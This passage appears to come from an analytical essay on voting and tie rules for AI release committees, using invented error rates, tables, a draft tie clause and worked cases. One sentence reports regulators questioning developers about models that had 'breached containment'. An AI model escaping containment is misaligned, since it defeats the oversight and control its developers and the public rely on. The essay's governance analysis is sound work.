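The EU also has a voting body for AI, a scientific panel of independent experts, though it cannot block a release. Under the AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert.

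The European Commission appointed 60 experts, so an alert needs 31 votes. A 30–30 tie produces no alert, and neither does a vote of 30–5 with 25 members abstaining. The regulation has no separate rule for ties and does not give the chair a casting vote. The panel can add more detailed voting rules, but a casting vote would be hard to reconcile with the majority requirement, because 30 of 60 members are not a majority even if the chair has an extra vote.

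The panel's own rules may also include a "silence procedure", in which members usually count as agreeing unless they object in time. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), a separate body of government representatives, already counts members who don't reply to a written vote as agreeing. If the panel did the same for alerts, 25 members could help to issue one by ignoring an email, even though abstaining at a meeting would help to prevent it.

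A tie on this panel matters less than a tie on a release committee, because an alert only obliges the AI Office to assess the warning, normally within two weeks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) and the regulation, the office can then demand documents, evaluate the model or require safeguards, or it can close the case. The panel can also be useful without a formal alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 about models that had breached containment.

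The panel's most useful rule for a release committee is its lower threshold for requesting information. If a third of the panel (20 members) agrees, a member assigned to a task can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. A needless request for documents is a much smaller mistake than a false alarm about a model, so it makes sense to require fewer votes for one. A release committee could let a third of its members order another test, even though they could not stop the launch.

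### Whom a two-thirds rule protects

A supermajority rule favors whatever outcome follows when the committee falls short, so it is cautious only if that outcome is cautious. The table applies three rules to a release committee of nine, where two-thirds is six votes. In the last column, as in the EU, the committee needs two-thirds either to approve or to reject, and someone else decides if it deadlocks.

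| For and against release | Two-thirds to release | Two-thirds to stop | Two-thirds either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 | released | released | released |
| 5–4 | held | released | managers decide |
| 4–5 | held | released | managers decide |
| 3–6 | held | held | held |

On a nine-member committee, any four members can block a model's release if release needs a two-thirds majority, but any four can allow it if stopping it needs two-thirds. Under either rule, a company could truthfully announce that its safety committee decides by a two-thirds majority, and readers would not know which side the rule favoured.

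Although the third rule requires the same number of votes from both sides, it gives the same results as "two-thirds to stop" if the managers always want to launch. This is roughly what has happened with genetically modified crops, where the Commission writes the proposal and also decides after a deadlock. A company that wants equal thresholds should therefore let somebody who did not propose the launch decide after a deadlock, or state that the model then stays unreleased.

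Approvals for AI models already in use could also have an expiry date, as glyphosate's approval does. If the committee approved a model for only a year, the company would have to withdraw it unless enough members voted to renew, so a deadlock would no longer leave a doubtful model in service. The rule would need to prevent managers from extending the approval themselves, the way the Commission extended glyphosate's in 2022.

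## One AI release committee under different tie rules

Suppose a release committee has four members, who judge each new model independently and then vote. Each member objects to an unsafe model with probability 0.6 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. These invented figures describe members who rarely raise a false alarm but often miss a real danger.

Under an approval rule, the company needs three votes to release a model. Each member votes for an unsafe model with probability 0.4, so the probability of four votes is 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the probability of exactly three is 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.1536. In total, the committee lets through 17.9% of unsafe models. It holds a safe model if two or more members object, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0523, or 5.2%.

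Under a veto rule, the committee needs three objections to stop a release. It stops an unsafe model with probability 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.4752, so it releases the other 52.5% of unsafe models, but it holds only 0.4% of safe ones. The two rules give different results only when the committee splits 2–2, which happens for 34.6% of unsafe models and 4.9% of safe ones.

The last two columns of the table assume that the committee reviews 1,000 models, of which 50 are unsafe.

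| Rule | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Unsafe released, of 50 | Safe held, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members, three votes to release | 17.9% | 5.2% | 9 | 50 |
| Four members, three votes to stop | 52.5% | 0.4% | 26 | 4 |
| Four members, one with a casting vote | 35.2% | 2.8% | 18 | 27 |
| Five members, simple majority | 31.7% | 0.9% | 16 | 8 |
| Four members, all must approve | 2.6% | 34.4% | 1 | 327 |

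If the company picks a member at random to hold the casting vote, that member is equally likely to be on either side of a tie. The casting vote then works like the fair coin toss that *More, better or different?* (2024) suggests for applying theorems about odd-sized juries to even ones. With this rule, a committee of four gives exactly the same results as a committee of three, so the fourth member adds nothing.

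Adding a fifth member works better than a casting vote on both counts, but it makes release easier when the committee must approve it. A majority takes three votes with either four or five members, so the new member can supply a missing vote for release but cannot cancel one, however cautious they are. If OpenAI's committee approves launches by simple majority, Paul Christiano can make a release less likely only by persuading colleagues. If the committee can only halt launches, his vote makes a halt easier.

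### When a tie should block a release

After a tie, the company has to compare two expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the model is unsafe, *R* the loss from releasing an unsafe model and *D* the loss from delaying a safe one. Blocking the release is better if *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*.

The value of *p* depends partly on the tie itself. If 5% of models are unsafe, the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 19 before the vote. A tie is about 7.1 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (34.6% against 4.9%), so a tie raises the odds to 7.1 to 19, and *p* is about 27%. Blocking then has the smaller expected loss whenever *R* is more than 2.7 times *D*. The same ratio follows from the table, where the approval rule blocks 17 more unsafe models and 46 more safe ones than the veto rule, and 46 divided by 17 is 2.7.

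A tie here is evidence of danger because these members seldom object to safe models. Each objection multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by six, while each vote for release divides them by only 2.25. If members were wrong equally often about safe and unsafe models, the votes in a tie would cancel out and *p* would stay at 5%. Blocking would then be better only if *R* were more than 19 times *D*. If members were nervous, objecting to 90% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, a tie would lower *p* to 0.7%, and blocking would be better only if *R* were more than 135 times *D*.

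A company therefore needs to find out how its members tend to err, which is hard. It can compare old votes with what later happened to the models it released, but it learns much less about the ones it held. The starting probability that a model is unsafe is also uncertain. With the original error rates, if only 1% of models are unsafe, a tie justifies blocking when *R* is at least 14 times *D*. If 20% are unsafe, *R* needs to be only a little more than half of *D*.

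The strongest reason to think *R* is large is that some releases are permanent. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that a company offering a model through its own servers can check who its customers are and restrict access later. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can make copies that nobody can recall.

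Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. A model that finds security flaws could help defenders repair them, and a month's delay leaves those flaws open for another month. *D* is normally the harm from waiting until the next vote rather than from losing the model permanently. *D* grows if the committee has no date for voting again, so a company that wants a cautious default also has a reason to set a deadline.

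### How many votes to require

The same reasoning shows how many votes a release should need. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the best rule for a committee choosing between two options. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, restate the rule as weighting each member's opinion by that member's reliability and comparing the total with a threshold. The threshold depends on how likely each state of the world was beforehand and how bad each of the two mistakes would be.

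When all members are equally reliable, only the number of objections matters. The next table returns to the four original members and a 5% starting probability.

| Objections | Probability that the model is unsafe | Block if *R* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 487 × *D* |
| 1 | 2.7% | 36 × *D* |
| 2 | 27% | 2.7 × *D* |
| 3 | 83% | 0.2 × *D* |
| 4 | 99% | 0.01 × *D* |

The veto rule is best if *R* is between 0.2 and 2.7 times *D*, the approval rule is best between 2.7 and 36 times, and requiring all four votes is best between 36 and 487 times. Above that, even a 4–0 vote is not strong enough evidence for release, and the company needs better tests rather than a stricter voting rule. The same committee could sensibly require three votes to offer a model on the company's servers and four to publish its weights.

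Nitzan and Paroush (1984) show in *Are qualified majority rules special?* that the best majority requirement depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group, so no single fraction, such as two-thirds, is right for every committee. Suppose *R* is 190 times *D*, which makes the expected loss from release ten times the expected loss from holding the model before anybody votes. If members are right 80% of the time about both kinds of model, each vote in the winning margin changes the odds by a factor of four. A 3–1 vote for release has a margin of two, so it changes the odds by a factor of 16, which is more than the ten needed. If members are right only 60% of the time, even a 4–0 vote changes the odds by a factor of only about five, so the company should hold the model however the committee votes.

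In theory, members of unequal ability should have unequal votes. Suppose one of the four is an expert who objects to 90% of unsafe models and only 5% of safe ones. Under the formula in Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's paper, the expert's vote should count almost exactly twice. After a 2–2 split, the probability that the model is unsafe is 53% if the expert objects and 8% if the expert approves, so treating the two ties alike would waste information. But a company can rarely measure its directors' error rates, and managers who choose the weights could easily favour the members they agree with. Asking everyone to read the expert's reasons before voting is a safer way to use the expert's knowledge.

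### Members who read the same report

The calculations assume that members make mistakes independently, but part-time directors mostly rely on tests run and summarised by the company's staff. Suppose that half the time all four follow the company's summary and vote the same way, with the error rates of a single member, and that the other half of the time they judge independently.

The approval rule then lets through 29% of unsafe models instead of 17.9%, and the veto rule 46% instead of 52.5%. The choice of default matters less because ties are half as common. A tie still raises the probability that the model is unsafe to 27%, since it can happen only when the members have judged for themselves. Agreement, however, becomes weaker evidence. After a 4–0 vote for release, the probability is 1.4%, about seven times as high as when the members were independent.

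Li and Hai (2026) measured this problem in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. A model asked several times made nearly the same mistakes each time, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one. For freely downloadable models from different families, the average correlation between the tendencies behind their errors was about 0.6.

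With correlation that high, adding members helps little. By Li and Hai's formula, if each member catches 60% of unsafe models, a committee of unlimited size that decides by majority would still let through 37% of them, compared with 40% for one member. Li and Hai also show that if errors are more correlated for bad cases than for good ones, unanimous approval can be a warning sign.

Their results support setting the threshold according to how bad each of the two errors would be. This reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting, and allowing for correlation reduced them by about another 3%. Human directors may be more or less alike than language models, and nobody has comparable data on them. A company could still make its committee members more independent by giving them test results from different sources and having them write down a first opinion before they talk.

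### Voting against one's own judgement

A member who votes strategically might not vote for what the evidence seems to show, because a single vote changes the result only when the other members split in a particular way, and how they split is also evidence.

Suppose the company requires all four votes for release, and *R* is ten times *D*. Dev thinks the model is unsafe. His objection makes a difference only if the other three approve, and in that case the probability of danger is 2.7% even after counting his doubts, as the table shows. At that level release is the better choice, so Dev votes for it. If everybody reasons this way, their approvals become less informative. Worried members end up voting for release about 40% of the time. The committee then lets through 16.9% of unsafe models, instead of the 2.6% it would let through if members voted honestly, and holds 21.9% of safe ones. The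 three-vote rule with honest members lets through about as many unsafe models and holds only 5.2% of safe ones.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in 1998. According to the summary in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024), they found that requiring unanimity can make a large jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Conviction corresponds to release here because both need everybody's vote.

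The problem comes from using unanimity when *R* is too small relative to *D* to justify it. If *R* were 100 times *D*, a 2.7% risk would be too high, and Dev would do best to object. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich credit Austen-Smith and Banks with the general principle that, among equally able members, the best rule is one under which nobody gains by voting against their own opinion. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also prove that the best rule with equal votes is the same whether members vote honestly or strategically. Their proof assumes that members share the same aims, and it does not hold when some opinions are firmer than others.

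Laboratory evidence partly supports the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants under a unanimity rule voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, but the theory predicted individual votes better than group decisions. Real committees also talk before they vote. The main defence of unanimity, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds discussion and mistrials to the theory. According to *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), discussion fully solves the problem only if members have very similar preferences.

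Members could also coordinate. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2024), in *Efficient equilibria in common interest voting games*, find that when members coordinate as well as possible under unanimity, adding members beyond a certain number makes no difference. In the committee of four, when *R* is ten times *D*, the best plan under unanimity is for two members always to approve and the other two to vote on the evidence. The expected loss under this plan is still nearly twice that under the three-vote rule.

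Bouton and colleagues propose letting each member consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if a majority consents and nobody vetoes it. In their example, three people share the same aim and each receives a clue that is right two times in three. Under unanimity, about 88% of their decisions match what their combined clues support. Under the proposed rule all of them can, because a member can express doubt without blocking the proposal. The rule suits bodies such as international organisations, whose members insist on a veto. A release committee does not need to give every member that power, and doing so would let one person block a model for any reason. It could still separate dissent from veto, but allow a veto only on grounds listed in advance, such as a test the company has not run.

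### Bargaining over a known default

Members who disagree can also bargain, and the default affects what they can get. Suppose Ana would accept a release after one more week of testing, Ben after three weeks, Carla after five and Dev after eight, while the managers want to wait as little as possible. Under an approval rule, the managers need three votes, so they have to wait five weeks to get Carla's. Under a veto rule, they only need two members not to vote to stop the release, so waiting three weeks is enough to satisfy Ana and Ben.

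These figures depend on how bad each member thinks the alternative is. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who offer voters a take-it-or-leave-it school budget. The worse the outcome if voters refuse, the larger the budget they will accept. Similarly, if Carla came to see a missed launch as a disaster, she might settle for two weeks. The managers would then need to wait only three weeks, even under an approval rule.

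Romer and Rosenthal note that the law usually fixes the fallback budget, so the officials cannot change it. Managers at an AI company have more freedom. They can announce a launch date or sign contracts with customers before the committee votes, which makes it harder for the committee to refuse. A company that wants real scrutiny should ban such commitments until the vote.

A milder fallback weakens the managers' threat. In Oregon, the fallback for school budgets was often zero or close to it until 1987, when the state raised it to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets. Similarly, a committee can more easily refuse an update when customers can keep using the previous model.

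An approval rule creates the opposite danger, because any two members can demand something in return for a vote. They may properly demand more testing but not a bigger budget for a favourite project, and the written record may not show the difference. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2019) quotes an early Uber shareholder who alleged in 2017 that the investment firm Benchmark, which had a representative on Uber's board, was holding up the search for a chief executive and bargaining over board seats. A veto rule gives the same leverage to two members who favour a launch, since they can refuse to stop a dangerous model until they get what they want.

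Donaldson and colleagues also describe a kind of deadlock that no default would resolve. In their theory, directors with different preferences may keep a policy that all of them think is worse than the alternative, because each fears that the better policy would be too hard to replace later. In a release committee, all four members might agree that a new model is safer than the one in use. Two might still block it because they hope for a much more restricted model next year and expect their colleagues to lose interest in further restrictions once the new model is in place. The problem does not arise if members care only about the present vote, so shorter terms may help, although the committee would also lose experience.

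### Ties after the launch

Even under an approval rule, a tie after launch usually leaves the model in use, because the committee is then voting on whether to withdraw it. If the four members vote on withdrawing an unsafe model with the same error rates as before, they reach the required three votes only 47.5% of the time. A model approved last year can therefore stay on the market even if it could not win approval today.

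Members who foresee this have a reason to resist at the start. Donaldson and colleagues cite work by Dziuda and Loeper on politicians who reject a useful temporary measure because it would become the new status quo. Carla might likewise accept a one-month trial of a doubtful model if it ended automatically, but refuse if two colleagues could keep the model going afterwards. An expiry date would make it easier both to start the trial and to withdraw the model.

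The case for letting a tie withdraw a model is weaker than the case for letting it block a launch, because people may have come to rely on the model. A hospital that has built the model into its records system loses more from a sudden withdrawal than from a late launch. But an incident serious enough to prompt the vote also makes it more likely that the model is unsafe. If that probability is already 20% before the members vote, a tie raises it to 64%, and withdrawal is better even if the loss from keeping an unsafe model in use is only 0.6 times the loss from withdrawing a safe one. A short suspension is a reasonable compromise, since the company can restore the service if the model turns out to be safe.

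### Published proposals for AI committees

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest list of choices for the voting rules of an AI ethics board, their term for a body meant to promote a company's ethical behaviour. The list covers the required majority, quorum, abstentions, proxies and emergency meetings, but not ties. This gap is notable because three of the five boards whose sizes they give had an even number of members: 22 on Meta's Oversight Board, 20 on Microsoft's AETHER Committee and eight on Google's short-lived advisory council.

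They warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board "towards inaction". Whether that is dangerous depends on what happens by default when the board doesn't act. They also suggest that a company's directors might be allowed to override the board by the same majority the board reached. A tie leaves no majority to match, so a company adopting this rule would have to say whether its directors could override a tied vote.

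Their advice on emergencies is more useful. A board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to a crisis, and it can do little if the company does not ask it. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities and other institutions binding power to stop military or abusive uses of AI research. Affected communities would have as much say as technical experts, and the veto would apply to transferring and deploying the work, not to studying or publishing it. The paper's sample charter for a university committee has eight voting members and requires five votes and written reasons for a veto. A 4–4 split therefore doesn't produce a veto,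 which is odd for a proposal meant to give ethical objections force.

If the committee's members had the error rates used above and a veto took five votes, it would fail to stop 41% of dangerous uses. Lowering the threshold to four votes would cut that to 17% and raise the share of harmless uses blocked from 0.04% to 0.5%. Sahoo and colleagues worry about hostile groups capturing the committee, which is a fair reason not to make a veto too easy. But requiring five votes also makes it easier for a captured half of the committee to protect a dangerous project.

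### A draft tie clause

The following clause is for a committee of four at a company that considers an unsafe release between 2.7 and 36 times as bad as a delay.

1. **Motion.** The company may release a model only after the committee passes the motion "approve the release". The motion names the version, the form of release and the date on which the approval ends.
2. **Votes.** The motion needs three votes in favour, however many members attend. Nobody has a casting vote.
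3. **Recusal and absence.** A member with a personal financial interest that the others do not share must withdraw before the committee sees the test results. A reserve member, whom the board names each year, votes in place of anyone who withdraws or cannot attend.
4. **Second vote.** If exactly two members vote in favour, the committee votes once more within 30 days. Any two members may order further tests in the meantime. If the motion fails again, the company may resubmit the model only after changing it or its safeguards.
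5. **Referral.** The committee may ask the board for staff, money or an outside opinion. The board may not approve the release itself.
6. **Reasons.** Within five days of a tied vote, each member sends written reasons to the other members and the board.
7. **Suspension.** The company must suspend a released model as soon as two members request it in writing. The committee votes within 14 days, and the company may restore the model only if three members agree.

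The clause allows only one second vote because repeated votes make release more likely. If members judged the model afresh after each tie, a second vote would raise the share of unsafe models released from 17.9% to 24.1% and lower the share of safe models held from 5.2% to 0.6%. This trade is worthwhile unless *R* is more than about 14 times *D*, in which case the company should require new test results before the second vote. If the company could instead resubmit any rejected model, and members judged it afresh each time, an unsafe model would have a 45% chance of passing within three attempts. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* describes a similar trade-off for groups that consider proposals one after another, where requiring unanimity causes excessive delay and requiring too small a majority lets poor proposals through.

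### Four cases

The committee splits 2–2, with Ana and Ben voting for a release and Carla and Dev voting against it. The company holds back the model, and all four members explain their votes within five days. Carla's reasons show that she doubts one safeguard, so she and Dev order a test of it. If the safeguard works, she can change her vote within the month and the company can launch. If Dev's reasons concern the budget, the board can see that too, but it still cannot release the model over his objection, because the rule that protects members who object for good reasons also protects him.

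Ben recuses himself before seeing the results because he owns shares in a start-up that will sell products built on the model, and the reserve member takes his place. Because he leaves before the results are known, nobody can challenge his shareholding just to remove a vote they expect to lose. Without a reserve, the remaining three would all have to agree, and they would release 6.4% of unsafe models and hold 27.1% of safe ones. If two of the three votes were enough, as under Delaware's ordinary rule, they would release 35.2% of unsafe models and hold 2.8% of safe ones. The reserve keeps one conflict of interest from making the standard that much stricter or more lenient. In Delaware the reserve must also be a director.

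**An absence.** Dev is ill on the day of the vote, and the reserve is travelling. Ana and Ben vote for release and Carla votes against. Two votes in favour are not enough, so the release is delayed and the committee votes again within 30 days. Opponents gain nothing by staying away, because an absence counts the same as an objection. Supporters have a reason to make sure everybody can attend, and the managers, who choose when to submit the model, can no longer gain by picking a day when a likely opponent is away.

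**An emergency withdrawal.** Two weeks after a launch, customers discover that the model will help them break into hospital computers. Carla and Dev ask for a suspension, and the company switches the model off that day without waiting for a meeting. The clause requires the company to act on their request, so the committee doesn't have to pass a motion by email, which in Delaware would normally need every member's consent. When the members meet, they split 2–2, and the model stays off until a third member is satisfied. If the company had published the weights, the same request would only make it take down the download page, and anyone with a copy could keep using the model.
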